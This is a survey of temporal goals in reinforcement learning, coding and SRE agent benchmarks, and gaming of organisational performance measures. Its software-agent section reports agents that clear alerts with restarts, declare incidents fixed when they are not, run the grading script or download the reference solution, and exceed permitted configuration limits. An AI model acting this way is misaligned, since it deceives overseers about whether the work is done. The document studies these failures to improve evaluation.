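Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study more broadly which tasks a Markov reward can express, without using temporal logic. Such a reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of traces. For each, they find tasks that no Markov reward can express.

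The simplest example has two states with two actions each, so there are four policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Three of them are acceptable. Suppose a controller may open a vent by day, by night, or not at all, but not both by day and by night. For all three acceptable policies to be optimal, opening the vent must carry no penalty at either time. Then opening it at both times carries no penalty either, so the forbidden policy is also optimal.

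The conflict disappears if the acceptable policies may earn different amounts. With a penalty of 1 for each opening, the acceptable policies earn 0, −1 and −1 per day, and the forbidden one earns −2. This makes the result less damaging than it first appears, although the agent now prefers some policies to others that the designer considered equally good. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that, for a known environment, finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when such a reward exists for some classes of tasks, including multi-objective and risk-averse ones.

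### What finite data cannot settle

Even a correct objective may be impossible to learn with guarantees. The usual standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The user chooses an accuracy and a confidence level, such as within 0.1 of the best possible value with 90% confidence. The algorithm must then achieve both after a number of samples that depends only on them and on the number of states and actions.

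Yang, Littman and Carbin prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if its truth can always be determined within a fixed number of steps. "The store is cold from step 6 to step 10" meets this condition, but F p, G p, GF p and FG p do not.

Two environments are enough for the argument. In both, the agent starts in a middle state with two actions. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with a tiny probability ε, and action 2 leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise, the agent stays in the middle state and can try again. The second environment is the same except that the two actions are swapped.

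The best policy repeats the right action and reaches the goal with probability 1, however small ε is. Repeating the wrong action leads to the trap with probability 1. Until the agent has seen a move out of the middle state, the two environments look identical and it can only guess. After N samples, the probability that it has seen no such move is at least (1 − ε)^N. For 90% confidence it therefore needs

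N ≥ log(0.2) / log(1 − ε).

This is about 160 samples for ε = 0.01, 16,000 for ε = 0.0001 and 1.6 million for ε = 0.000001. Since the agent doesn't know ε, no number of samples chosen in advance is guaranteed to be enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin extend the argument to every formula whose truth can't be determined in a fixed number of steps. In their tests of existing learning algorithms, the number of samples needed rose sharply as the transition probability fell.

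Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety goals such as G p, and attributed it to abrupt changes in the best policy. Suppose an old compressor keeps the store cold at each step with probability 1 − δ, and a new one has a 1% chance of working forever but otherwise fails at once. If δ = 0, the old compressor satisfies G p with certainty. If δ is one in a million, the old compressor will eventually fail, so its probability of satisfying G p is 0 and the new compressor is the better choice. No finite test can rule out every positive δ, so testing can't establish that the old compressor is better.

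This difference barely affects a discounted reward. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per cold step, the old compressor is worth 100 if δ = 0 and 99.99 if δ is one in a million. The new one is worth 1 in both cases. Because discounted rewards give little weight to late events, they allow PAC guarantees but cannot express these formulas exactly.

For most cold stores, the discounted ranking is probably sensible, because their compressors don't need to last forever. A designer who cares about a known period can write it into the formula and regain the guarantee.

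### What the methods now guarantee

A weaker guarantee is that the agent's policy becomes optimal in the limit, with no bound on how long this takes. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proved in 2024 that this is possible for every LTL formula. Its algorithm translates the formula into an average-reward objective, then solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors ever closer to 1.

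In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) strengthen the guarantee for goals of the form F p. PAC learning would be possible if the learner knew the smallest transition probability in the environment. It doesn't, so their algorithm guesses. At stage k, it assumes that the smallest probability is at least 1/2^k and collects enough samples that, if the assumption is correct, it is within 1/2^k of the best policy, with a failure probability of at most 1/2^k.

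At some stage the guess becomes low enough to be true. Later, the permitted error becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within that error is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage on. But the user can't tell when that stage has come, because it depends on the unknown probabilities.

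The result also matters for maintenance goals, because satisfying any LTL formula reduces to reaching a region from which the agent can satisfy it with certainty. For FG p, that region contains the states from which the agent can get the store cold and keep it cold.

For a single run without restarts, Kazemi and colleagues combine the automaton with average reward. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and can reset the automaton to its starting state at any time for a penalty. If the door opens after the agent has committed, the agent can reset, cool the store and commit again. With a large enough penalty, a standard learning algorithm converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

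The guarantee requires that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other, which a permanent breakdown would rule out. It also requires a formula that stays true when any finite sequence of steps is added to the start of the trace. F p, GF p and FG p meet this condition, but G p does not. The guarantee covers only policies that choose actions using only the current states of the environment and the automaton, which excludes the controller with ever longer cold spells.

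FG p can be too strict for this method. If the door opens at random forever, no policy can keep the store cold for good. Every policy then satisfies FG p with probability 0, so the formula gives the agent no reason to keep the store cold 99% of the time. Using the fraction of cold steps as the objective does give it a reason, because that fraction is 0.99 for such a store and 0 for one that is always warm.

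Recurrence has the opposite weakness when combined with a second objective. Kazemi and colleagues consider an agent that must satisfy GF p and, subject to that, maximise an average reward for being outside the target. In the cold store, this reward could come from saving electricity. The best policy leaves the store warm for longer and longer spells between brief cold ones. It satisfies GF p and earns the same average reward as keeping the store warm all the time. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) describes a similar problem with discounted rewards, where no policy is best because the agent can always gain a little by postponing its next visit.

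Other recent results come with their own restrictions:

- *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal bounds on the number of samples for recurrence goals with a constraint. The learner needs a simulator that it can query from any state.
- *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves, under assumptions common in this field, that a policy that maximises its discounted reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. It calls guarantees for continuous states and actions an open problem, which leaves out most robots.

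Another option is to change the logic. Littman and colleagues argued in 2017 for a discounted variant of LTL, in which distant events matter less. Yang, Littman and Carbin conjecture that PAC guarantees are possible for a related group of objectives, which approach LTL as a parameter such as ζ approaches its limit, provided the parameter is held fixed. The guarantee would apply to the relaxed objective, so the choice between a state that holds early but intermittently and one that starts later but lasts would again depend on the parameter.

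### Maximum and minimum instead of a sum

All the rewards so far add up over time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control engineering, uses the best or worst moment instead. Let m(s) be the margin in state s, which for the cold store is again 5 minus the temperature, and let s′ be the next state under the best action. The value V(s) then follows one of these rules, known as Bellman equations:

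- Sum: V(s) = m(s) + γV(s′)
- Reach: V(s) = max(m(s), V(s′))
- Keep: V(s) = min(m(s), V(s′))

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the trace. For temperatures of 9, 7, 4.8, 5.3 and 6 degrees it gives:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −4 | −2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Reach value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Keep value | −4 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At each step, the reach and keep values are the scores of F p and G p for the rest of the trace, so a positive value again means that the formula is true. A long period of positive margins can offset a short failure in a sum, but not in the keep value. For example, fifty steps with a margin of 1 and one step with a margin of −10 add up to 40 without a discount, but the keep value is −10.

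In a reach-avoid problem, the agent has to reach the target without entering a forbidden region on the way. If g(s) is the margin to that region, the rule becomes V(s) = min(g(s), max(m(s), V(s′))), which still rewards the agent only for reaching the target, not for staying there.

Reach-and-stay problems can be solved in two passes. The first computes the keep value K(s), which is the lowest margin m the agent will encounter from s onwards if it acts optimally. The second applies the reach rule with K in place of m: V(s) = max(K(s), V(s′)). Under the plain reach rule, a cube that slides across its mark at top speed succeeds, because m is positive on the mark. K is negative there at that speed, because the robot cannot stop the cube in time, so the cube now succeeds only if it reaches the mark slowly enough for the robot to keep it there.

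These equations are harder to learn from than the sum. Suppose a store is stuck at a margin of −1 and the learner's first estimate of its reach value is 3. The update gives max(−1, 3) = 3, so the error never shrinks. A common remedy is to mix in the current margin:

V(s) = (1 − γ)m(s) + γ max(m(s), V(s′)).

With γ = 0.9, the estimate falls from 3 to 2.6, then to 2.24, and eventually to the correct −1. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves that repeated updates with its discounted equation converge to a single answer, and that the equation approaches the original as γ approaches 1. The paper's equation also accounts for the worst possible disturbance at each step.

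At a fixed γ, however, the mixture can have the wrong sign. If the margin is −4 now and 0.2 at every later step, the reach value should be 0.2. With γ = 0.9 the mixture gives −0.22, which wrongly implies that the store will never be cold. With γ = 0.99 it gives 0.16, which has the correct sign.

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) constructs a discounted value that keeps its meaning and is still the only solution of its Bellman equation. In a test where a simplified car had to avoid an obstacle, the learned values agreed with the undiscounted solution. The proof does not yet cover reach-avoid problems, disturbances or random environments.

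*Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) addresses goals that combine reaching a target, staying there and avoiding a forbidden region. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) works toward a common framework for the basic tasks. For a designer, the choice of equation matters as much as the choice of reward, because a learner that uses the reach rule will count passing through the target as success, however accurately it computes the value.

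## Software agents: passing a check once and keeping a system working

Developers usually test a software agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, on one task at a time. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, the agent receives a real software project and a description of a problem with it. The agent edits the code, and the task counts as solved if the result passes a set of automated tests. The next task starts from code that the project's own developers wrote, so the agent's earlier edits don't affect it.

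*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this snapshot-based evaluation. The agent gets credit if the target condition holds at the last step, and the agent normally chooses that step by declaring the task finished.

A final check is more informative for code than for a robot holding a cube, because a file stays as the agent left it. A test that passes today will fail tomorrow only if somebody changes the code or something the code depends on. Researchers therefore have to give an agent more changes to make to find out whether it can keep code working. A running online service, like the cold store, can fail again without anyone touching it, so an evaluator has to keep watching it after the repair.

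### Months of changes to one project

SWE-CI, published in March 2026, has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task consists of an old version of a project and a newer one, separated on average by 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes). Two agents have at most 20 rounds to make the old version pass the newer version's tests. In each round, an "architect" studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" changes the code to meet them. The next round starts from the changed code.

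Let n₀ be the number of tests that the old version passes, n* the number that the newer version passes, and n the number that the agent's current version passes. The score for a round is

a = (n − n₀)/(n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀, and a = (n − n₀)/n₀ otherwise.

If the old version passes 80 tests and the newer one passes 100, an agent whose code passes 90 scores 0.5, and one whose code passes 60 scores −0.25. The score for the whole task, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over the N rounds:

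EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γ^N a_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γ^N).

γ is normally at least 1, and values above 1 give later rounds more weight, the reverse of a discount factor. Suppose one agent scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 over five rounds, and another scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. With γ = 1, the first agent leads by 0.52 to 0.46. With γ = 1.5, the second leads by 0.59 to 0.48. As γ grows further, the score depends almost entirely on the last round, so EvoScore becomes in effect a final check at the end of a longer task.

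Raising γ also changed the ranking of real models. The MiniMax, DeepSeek and GPT models fell, while the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. The Claude and Doubao models hardly moved, because their leads or deficits were too large for the new weights to make much difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that the companies train their models differently, but did not test this.

EvoScore counts how many tests pass without tracking which ones, so an agent that fixes 20 tests and breaks 10 others still improves its score. A second measure, the zero-regression rate, tracks individual tests. It is the share of tasks with no regressions, which are changes that make a previously passing test fail. In those tasks, every test satisfies the temporal logic formula G(p implies G p), where p means that the test passes. Most of the 20 models had a zero-regression rate below 25%, and only two, both Claude Opus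 models, exceeded 50%.

These rates cover whole tasks, and the failure rate in a single round can be much lower. An agent that breaks something in only 7% of rounds, independently each time, has a 23% chance of finishing 20 rounds without a regression. The instructions also forbid the programmer to run any tests, so it cannot notice a regression before handing over its work. However, an agent that never changed the code would have a perfect zero-regression rate, so the measure means little without EvoScore.

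The results are also old for this field. Each company's newer models always had a higher EvoScore than its older ones, so the best current models probably break less than the ones tested.

### The agent's own code and the developers' code

A bad result in round 15 of SWE-CI could come from a difficult requirement or from what the agent did in the first 14 rounds. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* with SWE-Maintain, a benchmark published in October 2026.

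SWE-Maintain has 100 sequences of three tasks, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agent does the second and third tasks of each sequence twice. One run starts from code in which the project's developers solved the earlier tasks, and the other from the agent's own code. Both runs use the same instructions, model and hidden tests. Five agent programs, each with two inexpensive models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

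Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. When the tests of all earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, because on the first task of each sequence, where both runs start from identical code, the results differed by 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

There are two obvious suspects. The agent's code might be harder to work with even when it functions correctly, for example because it is badly organised. Or the code might already fail some earlier tests, and the agent might never repair them. Pan and colleagues tested this by splitting the later tasks according to whether the agent's own starting code passed all earlier tests:

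| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes them, and the new task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

Success here means that the new tests and all earlier ones pass. In the last row, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points, so working on its own code lowered the agent's success rate by at most half a point. This points to the second possible cause, the earlier tests that the code already fails.

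Part of the 21.9-point gap follows from the definition of success, since an agent that inherits a failing test cannot succeed without repairing it. But in those cases, agents also did 7.6 points worse on the new task alone. In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads text from a string. Its method dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. For the next task, the agent reused its faulty method in another part of the program and failed again. When it started from the developers' code, it used a correct method and passed.

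Inherited failures often involve code that never worked. At the start of the second task, the agent's code fails earlier tests exactly when the agent did not solve the first task. Agents solved the first task only 43% of the time on average, so about 57% of second tasks began with such a failure. Much of the 14-point gap is therefore the lasting effect of never reaching a working state, and only some of it comes from losing one.

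The runs from the developers' code give a cleaner measure of how often agents break things, because every earlier test passes at the start. Agents solved about 46% of the new tasks in these runs, but only 33.6% with the earlier tests still passing. Roughly one solution in four therefore broke something that had worked before.

The agents could not see the hidden tests, and each task began in a fresh session. In an ordinary project, an agent could usually run the tests for earlier work, and Pan and colleagues recommend that it do so before declaring a task finished. This would probably prevent many of the failures, but not all. For example, one agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developers fixed the problem throughout the file, while the agent changed only the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next.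 Later additions to the project relied on the wider fix, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests on the third task.

### Building a program from nothing

In SWE-CI and SWE-Maintain, people made the main design decisions before the agent started work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent in an empty folder instead. Its 36 problems have 196 checkpoints in total, and at each one the agent receives a new specification and has to extend its own program. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for pieces of text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. An agent whose first version assumes Python throughout will have to rewrite much of it.

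GPT-5.5 had the best result of the 15 models tested. It passed all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints, and passed all the new tests at 28.1%. So at least one older test failed at almost half of the checkpoints where its new features worked. As in SWE-Maintain, some of those older tests had never passed. No model completed all the checkpoints of any problem.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code's "structural erosion", the share of its complexity that sits in functions with many branches, which are hard to change safely. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 Python projects on GitHub. Instructing the agents to avoid common bad habits made their first versions cleaner, but in most cases the code still deteriorated from one checkpoint to the next. The instruction also lowered GPT-5.5's strict success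 rate from 14.8% to 9.2%.

SlopCodeBench cannot establish that the messy code caused the failures, because no agent attempts the same checkpoint from clean code. Pan and colleagues did compare agents working on their own earlier code with agents working on the developers' code. They measured six properties of the earlier changes, including size and complexity, and found none clearly linked to an agent failing on its own code at a task it had completed on the developers' code. However, their sequences had only three tasks, and the developers' solutions typically changed about 17 lines. Bad structure could well take longer than that to cause problems.

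### Repairing a running service

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services running. When a service breaks, an engineer has to find the cause and fix the problem while users wait.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents on 90 problems of this kind. Each problem starts a live system with simulated users and then introduces a failure, such as a wrong network port or errors when reading from a disk. The agent has 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis and repair the system. A program then checks whether the fault is gone and the system has recovered, using evidence such as the share of user requests that succeed.

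The best agent, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, mitigated 78.5% of the incidents. When Clark and colleagues added short, unrelated disturbances, its rate fell to 61.1%. Claude Code with the same model mitigated about 76% both with and without the disturbances.

Some of these failures require more than one check of the system. In a retry storm, slow responses make programs repeat their requests, and the repeated requests keep the system slow even after the original cause is gone. Clark and colleagues note that a checker has to keep observing such a system to tell whether it has recovered or relapsed.

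*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) makes this a general condition. The benchmark introduces about 60 faults into a live system over an hour, removing each after 4 to 12 minutes, and then observes the system for another 30 minutes. Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins, but every two minutes it receives the full history of alerts and can investigate and act.

The agent gets credit for a repair only if the check for the fault's symptom returns to healthy and stays healthy. If the symptom never appeared, the agent has to correct the faulty component to get credit. In an example from Tian and colleagues, an agent restarts a service and the symptom disappears, but it comes back before the benchmark removes the fault, so the agent gets no credit for that repair.

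The total score also includes credit for the steps before a repair. For each fault, the agent earns a third of the credit for linking it to the right alerts, another third for also locating its cause, and the last third for also repairing it. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, but repairs contributed only about 0.2 of those points. The highest repair rate of any method was 2.4% of the faults, achieved by a fixed script without a language model.

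It would be wrong to read the drop from 78.5% to 2.4% as the effect of requiring repairs to last, because almost everything else differs too:

| | SREGym | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Load | one failure scenario at a time | about 60 faults, with around six active at once |
| Finding the problem | the agent has an incident to resolve | the agent has to find faults among overlapping alerts |
| Time | 30 minutes | 4 to 12 minutes per fault, in turns of 110 seconds |
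| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Condition for a repair | the fault is gone and the system is healthy | the symptom goes away and stays away while the fault would still be active |

Tian and colleagues chose inexpensive models and kept the cost below $8 per run. These choices cannot fully explain the difference in results, since Kimi K2.5 was tested in both benchmarks. It mitigated about 40% of incidents in SREGym and at most 2.3% of faults in SRE-Marathon, although the agent programs and faults differed.

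Load and time probably have a large effect on the share of faults an agent repairs. With Kimi K2.5, a simple agent called ReAct repaired 50% of faults in runs with five faults, 18% in runs with ten, and 0.6% in the full runs. The shorter runs also left every fault in place until the end, which gave the agent more time, so they do not isolate the effect of load.

When agents acted in the full runs, they usually chose the right service but applied a remedy that didn't fix it, or they acted too late. These failures were a bigger problem than relapses. In one run, Claude Code tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the system rejected before it found the correct repair. Two minutes later, the benchmark removed the fault before the repair could take effect. In a successful run with the same type of fault, the service was healthy by minute 70 and the benchmark removed the fault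 at minute 72, so a run can count as successful even if the service stays healthy for only two minutes before the fault is removed.

### Repairs that fail after the agent stops

A better test of whether repairs last would give a strong model one incident and enough time, then keep checking after it has finished. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) comes close to this. It tests ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, on 20 incidents. The agent has an hour. After it stops, simulated users keep using the service for 180 seconds, and the service's speed and error rate must stay within set limits. The evaluator also restarts the affected service or repeats the event that triggered the fault, to see whether the repair holds.

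The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of the time. Across all models, 1,948 of 3,000 trials failed. In 782 of these, the agent's change was in place when it declared the incident resolved, but the change did not last through the restart or the next trigger. In 756, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits. Some trials are in both groups.

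In 1,638 trials, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but 41% of these trials still failed. In 340 of the failures, the repair was right but the service had not recovered when the agent stopped. Sometimes a queue of delayed work was still draining. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicated records, that the agent still needed to clean up. Another 329 trials failed a safety check, most often because the agent kept making changes and undid its own repair. For example, some agents corrected the limit on database connections and then raised it beyond the permitted maximum.

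Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly lack a sense of when to stop. In the terms used for BDI agents, the agents treat the incident as an achievement goal, whereas a maintenance goal would have kept them monitoring the service. Monitoring does not require further changes, though, and agents that made none after the full fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. The second group may have faced harder incidents, so the extra changes may not explain the whole difference.

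More reasoning helped little. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest. Given the uncertainty, the true effect could be zero. The average cost of a trial more than doubled.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 12 tasks, such as repairing a storage system or removing a crashed database node. Across 18 combinations of agent program and model, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair was durable, and 38.9% of the checks on whether the agent had cleaned up. Subtracting these percentages doesn't give the number of working repairs that later failed, because the checks were different and came from different sets of tasks. All the cleanup checks came from two tasks.

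Gao and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents stopping at a visible sign of success. For example, an agent may correct a network setting in the running system without saving it in the configuration file. The network then works and passes any immediate check, but the fault returns at the next restart.

### Restarts that clear an alert

An agent may produce a state that does not last because it cannot do better, because it has not noticed that more is needed, or because it is aiming to pass the check and needs the state to last only that long. Only the third case is exploitation of a momentary check, but the trace can look the same in all three.

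ITBench, an earlier benchmark for IT agents, offers the clearest documented opportunity for such exploitation because it counts an incident as mitigated once its alert clears. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that keeps restarting pods, the units in which the system runs its programs, can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems. Restarting the pods clears the alert without fixing the defect. If the defect brings the symptom back, the next restart clears it again, and the service behaves like trace C of the cold store, which satisfies even the formula for reactive maintenance.

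This shows that the check is weak, but not how often agents exploit it. Restarts are also a normal part of an operator's work. In SREGym, 29% to 40% of the changes Claude Code and Codex made to the system were commands of a type that restarts services. SREGym's checker examines the live system instead of the alerts, so a restart that left the fault in place should have earned no credit. The agents may simply have thought a restart was the most promising repair.

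Incident-Arena provides some evidence about intent in newer models. Fu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra read the trial records and rate how suspicious each agent's behaviour was. Their category for exploits covers strategies meant to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair, such as deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting fix. The category also includes other tricks, so we can't tell from its size how common this one is. Different AI judges also disagreed considerably in some cases.

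Some agents also try to cheat by looking for the grading material, and a longer observation period would not stop them. In InfraBench, Gao and colleagues flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands as risky, and 22 of those were attempts to find or use the grading material. One agent ran the grading script, and another downloaded the reference solution.

So far there is much more evidence of agents that stop too early or make fragile repairs than of agents that deliberately time a recovery for the check. Incident-Arena hides its checks from the agent. To help separate these explanations, researchers could tell half of the agents that the service will face a restart and three more minutes of traffic. A much higher pass rate in that half would mean that agents can make lasting repairs but often don't attempt them. A similar pass rate would suggest that they lack the ability. Even a large difference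 would not prove exploitation, because an agent without the warning might believe that its job was to get the service working again.

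## Organisations: targets met on the day of measurement

Timing is easier to establish in organisations than in software agents, where it is often hard to tell whether the agent timed a recovery for the check or stopped too early. Managers usually know the measurement date in advance, and researchers can compare what managers do on that date with what they do on other dates.

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a quantity that an organisation measures to judge its units or staff, such as the share of trainees who have a job. The people who set a KPI usually want it to stay at a good level. But measuring takes effort, so they often measure it only on a single date known in advance, such as the last day of the financial year.

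Suppose an inspector reads the thermometer of a cold store every Friday at noon. The owner wants G p, a store that is always cold. The inspector records only whether p held at those times, so a storekeeper who runs the compressor only on Friday mornings gets the same record as one who runs it all week. For each visit, the storekeeper has an achievement goal with a deadline, which is to get the store below 5 degrees by noon.

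A storekeeper who can choose when the inspector comes has even more freedom, and can wait for a cool night to call. If the storekeeper can choose any moment in the month, the requirement is F p for that month, even though the inspector takes only one reading.

Cooling the store only on Fridays is worthwhile because it saves electricity. People can't produce a state just for the day of measurement if it builds up over years and fades slowly, such as a workforce's ability to speak a foreign language. The cases with good data all concern states that people can easily produce for a short time, or dates they can move.

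### A job on the closing date

In 1982 the United States Congress passed the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), under which more than 620 local centres trained poor people and others who had trouble finding work. The aim was to raise their earnings permanently. To measure whether the training did so, an evaluator has to estimate what the trainees would have earned without it. One experiment that made this estimate covered only 16 centres, took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million.

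The Department of Labor therefore chose a quicker measure, the share of trainees who had a job on the day their centre closed their case. Each centre had its own standard for the year, adjusted for local conditions, and received a modest budget increase if it exceeded that standard. With a standard of 64%, for example, a centre that reached 65% would get the increase.

Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, trace how centres responded to this measure and how the Department then changed it. The measure's weakness was that centres decided when to close a case. The Department allowed this because training had no natural end, since a trainee might need a second course after the first. Under an earlier programme, some centres had kept people enrolled for two or three years after the last contact. JTPA required centres to close the case of anyone who had received no training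 services for 90 days.

That still left 90 days to choose from. A centre that wants the highest score should do the following:

- If the trainee has a job when training ends, close the case that day, because people in this group often lose their jobs again.
- If the trainee finds a job within the 90 days, close the case as soon as the job starts.
- If the trainee finds no job, close the case on the last day allowed.

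Courty and Marschke found that, on average, the centres did this. If the centres had been required to close each case on the day training ended, their employment rates would have been about 20 percent lower.

So the centres turned a measurement on a single day into a test of whether a trainee had worked at any time in the 90 days. A trainee could count as a success even if the job ended the next day. Suppose a jobless person has a 5% chance of finding work in any given week and each job lasts two weeks. This person has about a 9% chance of being in work on a date fixed long in advance, but a 49% chance of finding at least one job in 13 weeks.

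Waiting may also help the trainee if the staff use the time to look for a job for them. Courty and Marschke accept this is possible but give two reasons to think the score mattered too.

One is what happened at the end of the financial year. A centre usually reached that point with a stock of people who had finished training and had no job. Closing their cases would lower the centre's rate, either this year or next. Suppose that the standard is 64% and that the centre has closed 200 cases so far and has 10 idle ones:

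| Employed among the 200 | Rate so far | Rate after closing the idle cases | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 47.6% | close them, since the award is lost anyway |
| 130 | 65% | 61.9% | wait, since closing them forfeits the award |
| 150 | 75% | 71.4% | close them, since the award is safe |

The real centres followed this pattern, typically closing idle cases sooner when they were doing very well or very badly against the standard. It is hard to see how this could help the trainees, since whether a trainee needs more help does not depend on how many others at the centre have found work.

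The training centres that most often timed case closings to improve their scores had the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), Courty and Marschke conclude that this behaviour harmed the programme's true goal. They think that watching the caseload for the best closing dates took staff time away from training. The correlation alone could also arise because badly run centres trained people poorly and had more need to manipulate their scores.

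Some trainees counted as successes without any change in their employment. In a sample of 6,500 adults, between a quarter and a third already had a job when they started training, and many of those still had the same job at the end. They met the target condition from the start, like the simulated box that started above its circle. The Department's adjusted standards accounted for some trainee characteristics but left out employment histories to keep the system simple.

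### Thirteen weeks later

In 1990 the Department phased out the measures taken on the closing date and began measuring whether people had a job 13 weeks after their case closed, how many of those weeks they had worked, and how much they had earned. This follow-up period is separate from the 90-day limit on how long a centre could keep an idle case open. Congress's audit office had found signs that the old measures led centres to focus on placing people in jobs quickly, with no lasting effect on their skills.

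The centres now had less control over whether someone was in work on the measurement date, but they still knew the date. In early 1994 Courty and Marschke surveyed managers by telephone. They approached 16 centres, of which 13 took part and 11 answered the questions about the follow-up. Nine of the 11 said staff had begun tracking people until the follow-up period ended.

According to the managers, one centre called its former trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 to check whether they were ready for the follow-up survey, and offered counselling and placement help to anyone without a job. Another called in week 10 and urged those out of work to find a job by week 13. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing. One asked employers to be patient with their new staff. All the managers said that after the third month the centres offered no more placement help or counselling and did not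 contact the former trainees again.

A good training centre would do much of this anyway. Someone who loses a first job in week 5 is better off if a counsellor calls. But stopping in week 13 has no obvious basis in the trainees' needs. Courty and Marschke suspect that the reform may only have moved the centres' attention forward by three months.

That criticism applies more to the measure of whether a person is in work in week 13 than to the count of weeks worked. A call in week 10 can help someone find work by week 13, but the nine weeks they have already spent unemployed still lower the count.

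The survey can't establish how well the reform worked, because it was small, most managers answered from memory, and it collected no figures on the trainees' later earnings. Courty and Marschke also can't rule out that politics drove the rule changes, rather than a wish to stop the gaming. For instance, firms that sold classroom training had lobbied against a cost measure that the Department dropped at the same time.

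The law that replaced JTPA in 2000 extended the follow-up to six months, compared earnings before and after training, and added surveys of trainees and employers. The introduction to *Performance Standards and Improving Government Performance* cites a 2002 audit that found that gaming persisted and influenced who got access to services. Courty and Marschke also suggest measuring on a random date that the centres do not know.

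### Banks at the end of the year

A large bank has a reason to show a small balance sheet on the measurement date. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, scores big banks by how much damage their failure could do to the financial system. Those with the highest scores are called "global systemically important banks" and have to hold extra capital, which is expensive. Part of the score is based on amounts outstanding at the end of the year. A bank can lower those amounts by letting short-term contracts run out in December and entering into new ones in January.

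The Basel Committee calls this window-dressing. Its consultation paper *Global systemically important banks* (2024) describes the practice as "unacceptable" because it defeats the purpose of the score and may disrupt financial markets. Markets can suffer because the banks actually withdraw for a while, rather than only reporting a smaller number, and their customers have to find somebody else to trade with.

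The consultation is based on a study by Naylor, Corrias and Welz, which the Committee published in the same month. Banks might shrink at the end of December for ordinary reasons, such as a lull in trading over the holidays, so a lower figure in December than in September is weak evidence of window-dressing. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, the Committee found sizeable adjustments around the year-end, particularly in derivatives, and attributed about half of the observed contractions to window-dressing.

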